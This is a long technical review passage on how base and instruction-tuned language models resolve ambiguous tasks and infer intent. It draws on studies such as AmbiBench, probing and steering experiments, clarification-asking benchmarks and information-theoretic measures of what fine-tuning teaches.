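Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, tested this on davinci and text-davinci-002. Each prompt had 16 texts whose labels fit two rules. In one case, the texts labeled 1 were all positive film reviews and those labeled 0 were all negative restaurant reviews. The models then labeled 1,200 texts on which the rules disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews. The researchers tried to steer the models towards one rule by adding an instruction, replacing 0 and 1 with meaningful labels such as "negative" and "positive", explaining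 each example's label, or including examples that fit only the intended rule.

The table shows how often the models followed the intended rule with no help, and how many percentage points each kind of help added. "Standard" rules are the ones the datasets were made for, such as labeling by whether one sentence follows from another. "Alternative" rules use features such as length or capitalization.

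| | Standard rule, davinci | Standard rule, text-davinci-002 | Alternative rule, davinci | Alternative rule, text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Meaningful labels | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Examples that fit only one rule | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

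Instructions had almost no effect on davinci, as in AmbiBench, but labels, explanations and examples each raised its score by 12 to 19 points. So the base model could partly resolve an ambiguous task with this kind of evidence. It was still far from reliable, since its best score with such help was 65.5%.

When the task was ambiguous, both models usually labeled reviews by sentiment. They differed on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, where davinci tended to use shallow features, such as shared words, and text-davinci-002 tended to use the standard rule.

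### From zero to twenty examples

In the second AmbiBench experiment, the instruction is always uninformative, so only the examples can identify the rule. The model labels 20 sentences in turn, with the correct label of each shown before the next. Both features vary at random, so the two rules eventually give different labels for the same sentence.

Tamkin and colleagues compare the results with a Bayesian oracle, which guesses until the examples rule out one of the two features and is always right afterwards. The first labeled sentence can't do this, because it is not yet clear which letter means what. Each later sentence has a one in two chance of settling the question. After k labeled sentences, where k is at least 1, the probability that the task is still ambiguous is 2^−(k−1), and the oracle's expected accuracy is

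1 − ½ × 2^−(k−1) = 1 − 2^−k

An ideal learner would do slightly better than this, because when both remaining rules give the next sentence the same label, it will label the sentence correctly without having identified the rule. Its accuracy is 1 − 2^−(k+1).

A much cruder strategy also works given enough examples. A model could look for an earlier sentence with the same combination of features, such as another human outdoors, and copy its label, or guess if there is none. Since there are four combinations, this strategy's accuracy is 1 − ½ × (¾)^k. The table compares the three strategies.

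| Labeled sentences seen | Oracle | Ideal learner | Copying from a matching sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 63% |
| 2 | 75% | 88% | 72% |
| 3 | 88% | 94% | 79% |
| 5 | 97% | 98% | 88% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.95% | 97% |
| 19 | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

High accuracy after 19 sentences is therefore weak evidence that a model has worked out which feature matters. Accuracy on the first few sentences is more informative, because a learner that compares the rules improves much faster than one that copies. The earlier test with two examples doesn't have this problem, since its third sentence always has a new combination of features.

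The best model, text-davinci-002, was significantly more accurate than the human participants, though all the models fell well short of the oracle. The base model curie, with 6.7 billion parameters, reliably beat davinci, which is 26 times as large. Human-feedback training greatly improved accuracy at davinci's size but lowered it at curie's. T0++, an 11-billion-parameter model tuned on a large collection of task instructions, stayed near chance. By the end of the 20 sentences, even the smallest OpenAI models were producing valid labels, so formatting errors don't explain their low scores.

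Tamkin and colleagues conclude that models need both large size and human-feedback training to approach or exceed human accuracy. This conclusion fits the instruction test, but in the test with 20 sentences, two base models, curie and AI21's Jurassic-1 Jumbo, performed about as well as people. The human standard may have been low, however, because participants could get tired or distracted over 20 sentences.

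The researchers asked text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 to name the withheld category after 20 examples. The models sometimes could, especially for religious leaders and proper nouns, but they struggled with the other rules. This could be another case of a model using information that it can't report. We would also expect this result if the models copied labels from similar sentences without ever identifying a rule.

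### Two different base models

Davinci and text-davinci-002 do not share a base, so comparing them does not isolate what human-feedback training adds. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced the models' lineage from OpenAI's documentation in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*. OpenAI tuned davinci to make text-davinci-001, but it made text-davinci-002 from code-davinci-002, a later model trained on natural language and billions of lines of source code. Si and colleagues also list pretraining data as one of the main differences between davinci and text-davinci-002, and Tamkin and colleagues mention this possible difference in an appendix.

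text-davinci-002's advantage could therefore come from better pretraining, tuning, or both. Ye and colleagues' results make the first explanation plausible. On a test of identifying opinions about laptops, with three examples in the prompt, code-davinci-002 scored 97.0% and text-davinci-002 scored 85.4%. The tuned model did better on two other kinds of task, but on the rest it was similar to its base or worse, particularly when the prompt included examples. These tests did not use ambiguous tasks, and the base model was scored on only 100 items per dataset. Still, code-davinci-002 was clearly good at learning from examples before the tuning that produced text-davinci-002.

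Comparing curie with text-curie-001 probably isolates the effect of tuning better than comparing davinci with text-davinci-002. *Do large language models and humans have similar behaviors in causal inference* (2023) groups text-curie-001 with the tuned versions of the original GPT-3 models, and text-davinci-002 with the later GPT-3.5 series. If text-curie-001 did start from curie, tuning made the model worse at inferring the task from examples in the more closely matched pair. One pair of small models is not enough to show that this happens generally, and OpenAI did not publish the size of text-curie-001.

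*Seeing the Unseen* (2026) found a different result with newer matched pairs, though on another kind of task. It compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models at detecting illicit promotion, with 32 examples in each prompt. The tuned version was more accurate in all three families.

Even comparing a base model with its own instruction-tuned version doesn't isolate the ability to resolve ambiguity, because the tuning may have included similar tasks. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) calls a direct comparison unfair for this reason and mainly examines how base and tuned performance correlate across tasks.

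Repeating AmbiBench today would require different models. OpenAI's *davinci-002* page describes the model as a replacement for the original curie and davinci base models. Despite its name, it is not a version of text-davinci-002.

### Fine-tuning on ambiguous prompts

Tamkin and colleagues avoid the problem of different base models in their fine-tuning experiment by training davinci itself. They had noticed that OpenAI's human-feedback data included some instructions with examples. If some of those instructions were ambiguous, the tuned models could have learned to use the examples to identify the intended task.

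To test this, the researchers trained davinci on four of the six rules and tested it on the remaining pair, then repeated this with each of the other two pairs held out. Each training set had 272 prompts, 68 per rule, and each test used 240 prompts. The training prompts contained 4 to 20 labeled sentences each, so a training set would have included about 3,300 labeled sentences if the lengths were evenly spread.

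After this training, davinci matched text-davinci-002 on the unseen rules in all three cases. It appeared to be more accurate over the first eight examples, where copying from a matching sentence works least well, so the improvement probably reflects a better way of choosing between rules. Whether so little training can build an ability or only brings out an existing one is a separate question.

The control used the same kinds of sentence and the same rules, but only one feature varied within each prompt. For example, if the rule was about the subject, the sentences might mention both humans and animals but only indoor locations. Davinci did not improve after training on these prompts, so learning the format, the letters or the vocabulary can't explain the gain from the ambiguous prompts.

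However, the control also differs in that the model never had to ignore an irrelevant feature that varied. A second control could vary both features and state the rule in the instruction, so that the model would practice ignoring the irrelevant feature without having to infer which one it was. If this also improved davinci's performance, practice at inferring the rule would not be essential.

The unseen rules also closely resemble the training rules. All of them involve two features with two values each, and some of the sentence templates share a list of indoor locations. The result shows that the skill transfers to new features within this design, but it may not transfer to tasks with many possible rules.

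### What happens inside a model when examples fit two tasks

Later researchers looked at how models combine ambiguous and clear examples. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) studied Gemma-2 2B, one of the models in Hanna and Mueller's experiments, on turning present-tense verbs into the past tense. A verb such as "put" is an ambiguous example because its present and past forms are the same, so the task could also be to copy the word. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) uses similar cases, including Chinese characters that are the same in the simplified and traditional scripts.

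The Gemma researchers intervened on the information that passes from each example's answer to the position where the model produces its own answer. They replaced it with information recorded while the model processed other prompts:

- For the ambiguous examples, the replacement made no significant difference, whether it came from prompts with only ambiguous examples or only clear ones.
- For the clear examples, accuracy fell to almost zero when the replacement came from ambiguous prompts.
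- Accuracy also fell sharply when the replacement for the clear examples came from prompts in which every example was clear.

The last result suggests that the model represents a clear example differently when ambiguous ones are nearby, and that it needs this difference to avoid copying the word. This is good evidence that the model registers task ambiguity and uses clear examples to resolve it, at least for one simple task. However, moving activity between prompts can disrupt a model in other ways, so some of the drop may be unrelated to ambiguity.

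Models can also activate two tasks at once. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) studied prompts that pair products with their producers. Misleading examples such as "Hwasong-6: North Korea" also fit the task of naming a product's country. These examples reduced activity in the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) associated with producers and activated those associated with countries.

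More examples usually help, but only if they distinguish the tasks. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that adding context does not increase a measure of task ambiguity, on average over the text that could follow a prompt. A particular example can still make things worse, as the missile example does. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026), two Qwen models were more accurate with examples that identified the task than with the same number of ambiguous ones, and the gap generally grew as the number of examples rose from two to eight.

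Some tuned models also struggle to infer a rule from examples. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) had models sort messages into two folders according to one of 60 possible rules. They measured the squared error of the models' stated probabilities. Always answering 25% would give an error of 0.19. After 32 sorted messages, an ideal learner's error was below 0.0005, while GPT-6 Sol without reasoning still had an error of 0.078.

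When they could reason first, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 used both kinds of evidence well. After two sorted messages, a note that narrowed the 60 rules to 2 reduced GPT-6 Sol's errors as much as 9.5 more messages would have, and Claude Haiku 5.5's as much as 9.9. The figure for the ideal learner was 11.4. Davinci had to label each AmbiBench sentence immediately, so its scores don't show what a base model could do if it first wrote out the possible rules and checked them against the examples.

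## Whether tuning surfaces, suppresses or builds the ability

After fine-tuning on 272 ambiguous prompts, davinci matched text-davinci-002 on AmbiBench rules that were missing from its training. The fine-tuning could have taught davinci a new skill or brought out one it already had. The same question applies to the tuning that turns any base model into an assistant, and it has at least four possible answers.

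Tuning may expose a sensitivity to ambiguity that already affects what the base model writes, so that it also shows in answers to a user. If so, a good prompt should bring it out without further training.

Tuning may instead hide a model's sensitivity to ambiguity. If developers reward single, confident answers, the model could stop producing one reading of an ambiguous sentence while still representing both.

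Tuning may also let the model's existing sensitivity to ambiguity affect its answers. In that case, the base model's hidden states would differ between ambiguous and clear sentences, but the difference would not affect some outputs, such as the answer to "Is this sentence ambiguous?"

Or tuning may create the sensitivity by teaching a distinction that the base model's hidden states do not contain.

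| What tuning does | Probes | Output entropy | Training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposes | Work before and after tuning | Already higher for ambiguous inputs in the base model | Very little, or just a prompt |
| Hides | Work before and after tuning | Gap between ambiguous and clear inputs shrinks | None aimed at ambiguity, and a little more training might undo it |
| Connects | Work before and after tuning | For the outputs in question, a gap appears only after tuning | Little, since only the link is new |
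| Creates | Work only after tuning, once length and vocabulary are controlled | No gap in the base model beyond what difficulty explains | Usually more, depending on how complex the distinction is |

If a probe detects ambiguity in both the base and tuned models, this rules out only the possibility that tuning created the representation. Tuning may have exposed a representation that already affected the base model's output, or connected one that didn't. To tell which, an experimenter has to change the base model's hidden states and see whether its output changes. A drop in entropy after tuning is also hard to interpret, because tuning removes errors as well as alternative readings. More than one account can be true, since tuning could hide the second reading in a model's translations while also teaching it to ask questions.

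It is hard to argue that tuning creates the simplest kind of sensitivity to ambiguity. In Kamath and colleagues' scope experiment, the base Llama 2 models responded in the right direction about as often as the chat versions did. Regneri and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models that had no tuning, yet these models used context to separate the two meanings of an invented word. Each had only six layers and trained for 25 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor. Another language model wrote the children's stories used to train some of them, but not the recipes. Tuning could still create the ability to detect that the context leaves a word or sentence ambiguous, which is different from choosing a meaning that the context settles.

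### A matched experiment on moral framing

The closest matched comparison of a base model and its tuned version is about how the framing of a story affects a model's moral verdict, not about ambiguity. In *Decoded but Unused*, Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) took 100 dilemmas from the worlds of *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones* and wrote a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract version of each. They then asked the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B whether the actions were justified.

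The researchers measured the verdict as the model's logit for "Yes" minus its logit for "No". A logit is the raw score that a model converts into a probability. They also trained a linear probe on the last token's hidden state to tell sympathetic from condemning versions, and tested it on dilemmas left out of its training.

To see whether the framing could influence the verdict, they compared two directions:

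- δ_frame, the average hidden state after sympathetic versions minus the average after condemning ones
- δ_judge, the output weights for "Yes" minus the output weights for "No"

Moving the final hidden state along δ_judge raises "Yes" relative to "No". The alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

ρ = (δ_frame · δ_judge) / (|δ_frame| |δ_judge|)

It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

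| | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards "Yes" in sympathetic versions | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| Probe accuracy at the best layer | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Alignment at layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

A shift of 12.18 multiplies the odds of "Yes" against "No" by about 200,000. The base model's shift was indistinguishable from zero, even though the probe could identify the framing in it almost as well as in the tuned model. Konrad and colleagues conclude that the model already represented framing before tuning, and that tuning changed how it uses that representation.

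At layer 25, the alignment was 8.4 times as large after tuning. The exact ratio means little because the base model's alignment, 0.037, is close to zero. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,560-dimensional hidden states typically have a cosine of about 1/√2560, or 0.02, and if the base model's alignment had been 0.02, the ratio would have been 15. The more reliable finding is that the alignment is near zero in the base model and well above zero in the tuned one.

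Interventions on the tuned model show that it uses the framing information. Copying the last token's hidden state at layer 20 from one version of a story into another moved the verdict 52% to 89% of the way toward the source version's verdict, depending on which version was the source. Replacing the outputs of ten attention heads with their averages removed 59% of the shift, while doing the same to ten random heads had almost no effect.

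*Decoded but Unused* reports these interventions only for the tuned model, so the claim that framing has no causal effect in the base model rests on the fact that its verdicts did not shift when the framing changed. That is reasonable evidence, since the researchers varied the framing themselves, but it covers only "Yes" and "No" answers. A base model may not treat the prompt as a question that needs either word, as happened with "True" and "False" in the base Llama 2 models. It very probably uses the framing when it continues a story, because sympathetic passages tend to be followed by more sympathy. The evidence therefore supports "unused" only for this kind of verdict.

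The comparison also covers only one pair of models. Framing shifted the verdicts of nine other tuned models, but without results from their base versions for comparison, these shifts cannot show what tuning changed.

Other work on moral judgments partly supports the connection account. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?*, a study of 13 open models, found that the hidden-state directions behind moral judgments were recoverable in base models. Supervised fine-tuning reshaped these directions, but later preference training did not. If tuning generally built new links through a few attention heads, the heads' relative contributions should change a lot, but *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) found little change in seven pairs of models. Tuning mostly altered the total size of the heads' effects on moral examples, which fell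 by 13% to 48% in the four smallest models and changed less in the others. The tasks differ, so this result is more a reason for caution about generalizing from one Gemma model than a contradiction.

All of this bears on ambiguity only by analogy. A sympathetic story has signs of its framing throughout, and the probe was at least 85% accurate at every layer. Ambiguity depends on how the words combine, so it may not leave such an obvious trace. The scope experiment showed that base models already use the available readings when they continue a text. If the analogy holds, they lack a link from this sensitivity to explicit judgments about ambiguity.

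Tuning doesn't always supply that link. The chat versions of Llama 2 did no better than the base versions on Kamath and colleagues' true-or-false questions about readings. Konrad and colleagues' experiment could be adapted to ambiguity by replacing δ_frame with the average difference between ambiguous and clear sentences, and δ_judge with the direction that favors "Yes" when the model is asked whether a sentence is ambiguous.

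### Probes and directions that survive tuning

If tuning leaves a representation in place, a probe trained on the base model should still work on the tuned one. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this for truth and refusal, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

The truth experiments used simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". A probe trained on the base Llama model and applied to the tuned one was 81% to 99% accurate on six sets of statements, always within four percentage points of a probe trained on the tuned model. Adding or subtracting the base model's truth direction also steered the tuned model's "TRUE" and "FALSE" answers about as effectively as the tuned model's own direction did.

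For refusal, by contrast, adding the tuned Llama model's own refusal direction to its hidden states made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8% of them. Du and colleagues conclude that tuning changes the refusal direction. Their results are less clear for a version of Llama that had only supervised fine-tuning, where the base direction produced refusals 85% of the time. The base direction therefore seems able to trigger refusals after some kinds of tuning.

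Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) found in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* that probes trained on base models sometimes transfer to the tuned versions.

A probe for ambiguity might transfer well from the base model to the tuned one, because ambiguity is a property of the input, like the truth of a statement. Asking the user a question is a type of response, like refusing, and tuning might give it a new direction. A study that mixed ambiguity with question-asking could find poor transfer even if tuning had left the base model's representation of ambiguity intact.

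Du and colleagues also looked for a simple mechanism behind tuned models' greater confidence. They examined "entropy neurons", which are neurons in the last layer that act like a temperature setting on the output probabilities. If tuning hid readings by adjusting these neurons, undoing the adjustment might bring the readings back. However, the base and tuned models had largely the same entropy neurons with similar weights, so the researchers concluded that these neurons do not explain the difference in confidence. They compared the neurons' weights but not their activity, so tuning could still change how strongly other parts of the model activate them.

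### Identifying ambiguity and asking about it

A tuned model can label a question as ambiguous and still answer it without comment. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, measured both behaviors in ten tuned models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-14B. They used 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them ambiguous.

When asked, most models recognized ambiguous questions as ambiguous 60% to 80% of the time. When they had to answer the same questions, they almost always answered directly. The two Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on only about 5% of ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made these requests even rarer.

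The gap is real, but it partly reflects how readily each model labels questions as ambiguous. Most models also gave that label to many clear questions, and this tendency raises their scores on the ambiguous ones. A model that labels 75% of ambiguous questions and 60% of clear ones as ambiguous has an average accuracy of only 57.5%. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, with about 90% accuracy on clear questions and 15% to 27% on ambiguous ones, for an average of 53% to 59%. The models' ability to identify ambiguity was therefore modest.

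The models rarely asked for clarification partly because the researchers had told them to answer the questions. Someone taking a quiz doesn't normally ask the examiner what a question means. A response that gave a separate answer for each reading would also count as an answer rather than a request for clarification, although it handles the ambiguity well.

Su and Cardie suggest that training discourages models from expressing the ambiguity they can detect, because human raters prefer helpful answers. This is plausible, but their experiment included no base models, so it cannot show that models flagged ambiguity more often before tuning. A base model that seldom asks for clarification may simply be continuing a list of trivia questions with answers.

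In *AmbiSteer*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) tried to make three tuned models ask clarifying questions more often by changing their hidden states. The models take both images and text, and were given questions such as "What is the man holding?" about a picture of several men. A linear classifier trained on the hidden states of one of them, Qwen3-VL, identified ambiguous cases with 77.2% accuracy on one dataset and 93.8% on another.

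The researchers then computed a steering vector, the average difference between hidden states for responses that acknowledged the ambiguity and responses that did not. On the clarification dataset, Qwen3-VL asked for clarification on 3% of the ambiguous questions when this vector alone was added, 44% when it was only instructed to ask if a question was unclear, and 92% with both.

The models' internal information about ambiguity seems to have little influence on their behavior until an instruction makes it relevant. However, the vector also led the models to ask clarifying questions when the input was clear, so it mostly controls the type of response and not the detection of ambiguity. Riedler and colleagues got better results by letting the classifier decide whether to add or subtract the vector, which raised the average share of inputs handled appropriately from 59.0% to 77.0%. In effect,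 the classifier provided a link between detection and response that the models lacked or used too weakly.

Training can also build the ability. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on PACIFIC, a set of conversations about financial tables in which some questions need clarification. Before training, the models answered nearly everything directly. Afterward, they asked for clarification on 68% (Llama) and 71% (Qwen) of the ambiguous turns, and their choices on the clear turns got worse by only one or two percentage points.

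The answers improved much less. On turns where the model chose correctly between asking and answering, accuracy rose by 5 points for Llama and 10 for Qwen. On the ambiguous turns among these, accuracy after training was still only 28% for Llama and 18% for Qwen. Since the models asked on about 70% of all ambiguous turns, Llama asked and then answered correctly on only 19% of them, and Qwen on 13%.

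Su and Healey attribute the low scores to difficulty using the clarification, which is probably part of the explanation. But the simulated user gave useful information only if the model's question matched the one in the dataset. A model that was right to ask but asked about the wrong detail would get no help and would probably answer incorrectly. The low scores therefore reflect both poor questions and failure to use the replies. Deciding to ask seems easier to learn than working out exactly what is missing.

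Both models had already been instruction-tuned, so the study can show that further training changes an assistant's behavior quickly, but not that the underlying sensitivity came from pretraining.

### The argument from cheap fine-tuning

If a few hundred examples are enough to produce a skill, it is tempting to conclude that the base model already had it. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

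1. The training contained little information.
2. What improved was the skill itself, not the format of the answers.
3. So little information cannot teach a model a new skill.

The AmbiBench training was small. Davinci's prompts contained roughly 3,300 labels, and a choice between X and Y carries at most one bit, so the labels held at most about 400 bytes. Small changes to a model's weights can also have large effects. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. A hundred 32-bit parameters also hold 400 bytes.

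*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measured the length of the programs needed to make a model perform a task, counting any data or weights the programs contained. Programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks, but getting the best performance from a base model typically required megabytes or gigabytes. The tuned version of the same model reached that level with far shorter programs, so tuning had put a lot of useful information into the weights, or at least made it much easier to reach. One of the base models, Olmo 3, had already trained on instructions and worked solutions, so even a short program for that model would not show that ordinary web text had been enough.

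It is harder to establish whether the skill itself improved. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that models learn an answer's format early because it is simple, which can look like a sudden gain in ability. AmbiBench's control addresses this concern, since training davinci on clear prompts in the same format did not help. The fine-tuned models in PACIFIC rarely asked for clarification on clear turns, so they had also learned more than a habit of asking. They could still have relied on a shortcut, such as whether the question lacked a year or a product name.

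A little information can teach a new skill if the learner already has the concepts it uses. A person who understands cards, turns and points can learn the rules of a new card game in five minutes. Likewise, davinci may already have had representations of animals, places and negation, and learned from the ambiguous prompts to compare rules that use them.

A learner can identify a rule from a few labels even if it has never used that rule before, as long as the rule is among the candidates it starts with. For example, if it starts with 1,024 equally likely rules and each label eliminates half of those that remain, ten labels are enough to identify the right one, since log₂ 1,024 = 10.

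Donoway and colleagues go further and say that a single two-way label can provide many bits about the rule. This is possible if the label is very surprising. If only one of the 1,024 rules predicts X for some input, seeing X identifies the rule and provides 10 bits. But the learner would expect to see X only once in 1,024 times. On average, a two-way label cannot provide more than one bit about the rule, because the information cannot exceed the label's entropy. Donoway and colleagues are still right that a few examples can be enough if the model already has a small set of suitable rules.

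They propose measuring how much a model learns from its training data by the excess description length:

EDL = Σ_i ℓ_i − n × L

Here ℓ_i is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L is the average loss on new examples after training. If the losses ℓ_i on 100 examples add up to 40 bits and L is 0.1 bits, the EDL is 40 − 100 × 0.1 = 30 bits. With random labels, the EDL is close to zero on average, because the model learns nothing that helps with new examples.

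This measure makes it easier to defend the argument that an ability already existed if little training brings it out. According to *Bits That Count* (2026), bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In a controlled test, Donoway and colleagues first taught models a relevant skill, such as multiplication, which reduced the information needed for the later task by a factor of about 10 to 100. They also expect the EDL per example to fall steadily as the dataset grows if the ability already exists, and to rise at first if it doesn't. A very small experiment could be misleading, because learning the format can also make the EDL per example fall at the start.

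If a model needs little training to show an ability, that is therefore some evidence that the ability was already present, but how much depends on how much training a model without the ability would need. Vergara-Browne and colleagues account for this by defining the information a model contains about a task as the length of the shortest program that solves the task without the model, minus the length of the shortest one that solves it with the model. If a task needs 200 kilobytes without the model and 150 with it, the second program is short, but the model contributes only 50 kilobytes.

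A program that solved AmbiBench without a model would have to be long, because it would need to classify English nouns as animals, people and places. Much of what davinci contributes could be this knowledge of English rather than an ability to handle ambiguity. Showing that davinci needs little fine-tuning would not distinguish between the two.

A better comparison would hold the knowledge of English fixed. An experimenter could train one copy of a base model to ask a question when a sentence is ambiguous, and another copy to ask when a sentence mentions an animal or a time of day but not both. The second rule also depends on a combination of words, but writers have no reason to follow it. If the ambiguity rule had a much lower EDL at the same accuracy, the base model probably already represented the distinction. If the two rules had about the same EDL, the small number of examples would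 show only that the model learns such rules easily.

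## Whether spreading probability over readings is inferring intent

A base model can assign a sensible probability to each reading of "Delete the old files" without estimating what the person who typed it wants. It can derive those probabilities from text frequencies alone, whereas inferring intent also requires information about that person.

### Bayes' rule for a request

Let u be the words, s the speaker and g a goal the speaker might have. Intent inference estimates

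p(g|u,s) = p(u|g,s) p(g|s) / Σ_h p(u|h,s) p(h|s)

where the sum runs over all the possible goals h. The prior p(g|s) is how likely this speaker is to have the goal in the first place. The likelihood p(u|g,s) is how likely the speaker would be to choose these words if they had it. *PragReST* (2026) describes the likelihood comparison informally: a listener weighs what the speaker said against what they would probably have said under other intentions. Linguists call one version of this theory the Rational Speech Act framework, which *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) summarizes as Bayesian inference over a speaker's intended meaning.

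Suppose that Maria, a system administrator with a full disk, and Tom, an editor who has just finished a report, both say "Delete the old files." They could mean files that nobody has opened for years, or drafts that a newer version has replaced. With invented numbers:

| | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Prior for unopened files | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Prior for replaced drafts | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Chance of these words if the goal is unopened files | 0.4 | 0.1 |
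| Chance of these words if the goal is replaced drafts | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Posterior for unopened files | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Posterior for replaced drafts | 0.03 | 0.96 |

Suppose 80% of people who write this sentence mean unopened files. A model that tracks only this frequency gives that reading a probability of 80% for both Maria and Tom. That reading is correct for Maria, but if the model acts on it for Tom, it deletes his old source material and keeps the drafts.

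A speaker's habits can matter as much as their goals. If Tom nearly always says "old drafts" when he means drafts, he might call them "old files" only 2% of the time. If he also calls unopened files "old files" 40% of the time, the posterior for unopened files is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.018), or 0.69. The prior for Tom's meaning hasn't changed, but he now probably means unopened files, as Maria does.

The 80% is not a mistake either. It is the average of the right answers for everyone who writes the sentence:

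p(g|u) = Σ_s p(s|u) p(g|u,s)

If 82% of those writers resembled Maria and 18% resembled Tom (with the habits in the table), the average would be about 80%. So text frequency is the best estimate when nothing is known about the speaker. A base model conditions on the whole prompt, so a perfect text predictor would move from the average to Tom's own posterior as soon as the prompt described him. In principle, predicting text well enough therefore includes inferring intent. Whether real base models do this is an empirical question, and the hardest cases are speakers who mean something unusual by their words.

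The system in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) computes a posterior over a person's goals from what they do and say, using a language model only for the likelihood of the words. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) uses a language model in the same way to follow ambiguous instructions.

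### Andreas's argument that text predictors model writers

The best-known case that base models do infer intent comes from Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*. It can be broken into four steps:

1. People write with beliefs and goals that influence their text.
2. These stay fairly stable within a document, so estimating them from the beginning helps to predict the rest.
3. Training on prediction therefore leads models to represent them.
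4. These representations affect what the models write.

Andreas claims only that current models sometimes do this, approximately and in part.

The first two steps are mostly uncontroversial. Andreas notes that some text has no communicative purpose and some comes from automated processes. But someone who has just written that rutabagas are sentient probably has other unusual beliefs, and a good predictor should use that information.

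The argument is weaker when it moves from claiming that representing writers would be useful to claiming that models do represent them. A model might predict text well without representing writers, just as a word-pair counter can match the mixture without representing readings. The argument therefore needs evidence that training leads models to represent writers.

Andreas trained a small LSTM on 10,000 articles from a toy encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A believed one set of propositions, type B believed another, and type O believed everything in both sets, including contradictions. Each article contained ten propositions by a single, unlabeled author. A linear probe on the hidden state at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average hidden state for type-A articles, 89% of its output was type A.

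The probe's accuracy is about as high as it could be. If the two sets are separate and equally large, and each proposition is one token, the probability that a type-O author's first five propositions all come from the same set is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1/16. Even a perfect observer would mistake these articles for the work of type A or B. Since a third of the articles are by type O, the best possible accuracy is 1 − 1/48, or 97.9%.

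However, an author in this world is just a set of propositions. A network can identify the author by recording whether a proposition from each set has appeared, so the experiment can't distinguish modeling a writer from keeping track of a text.

The evidence from real text has a similar weakness. Andreas describes an LSTM that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 on 82 million Amazon reviews. One neuron predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and fixing its value controlled the sentiment of reviews the model generated. This supports the last step, since the representation affected the output. But words such as "terrible" also reveal sentiment, so the neuron may track the tone of the text and not the writer's attitude. Testing the neuron on sarcastic reviews would help to separate the two, because their wording can be positive when the writer's attitude is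 negative.

Another example comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions to which the most common answer online is wrong. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, about 38% of answers were true. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. The prompts gave no information about the test questions. The best result came from GPT-3, a base model, so a base model's answers can depend on who seems to be writing. But the prompts varied who was answering, while the questions stayed the same.

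The article's most vivid examples are weaker evidence about base models because Andreas generated them with text-davinci-002, a tuned model. In one, a physicist called Pat correctly predicts that a bowling ball and a leaf will fall at the same rate in a vacuum. In a version where Pat has never seen the demonstration, Pat predicts that the ball will land first.

### Shortcuts in tests of a character's knowledge

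The false-belief test better illustrates how shortcuts and real sensitivity to a person can coexist. John puts a book in a box, and someone moves the book to a basket, either in front of John or while he is away. The model then completes "John thinks the book is in the" or "John goes to get the book from the". If John missed the move, the right answer is "box".

In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) compared the probabilities of the two locations in 192 such passages. The passages vary the order and recency of the locations so that models can't rely on simple strategies. The researchers checked that the passages were not in OLMo-2's training data. The table shows how often OLMo-2 chose the old location at the end of its main pretraining, calculated from the published accuracies.

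| Model | "Thinks", John missed the move | "Thinks", John saw it | "Goes to get", John missed the move | "Goes to get", John saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56% | 31% | 4% | 0% |
| 13B | 94% | 81% | 54% | 10% |
| 32B | 98% | 65% | 83% | 25% |

The word "thinks" strongly biases models toward the old location, even when John watched the move. The 13B model chose the old location 94% of the time when John's belief was false, but also 81% of the time when it was true, so its high score on false beliefs is weaker evidence that it tracks them than it appears. Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that models learn stereotyped responses to words about mental states, and that these can outweigh the rest of the story.

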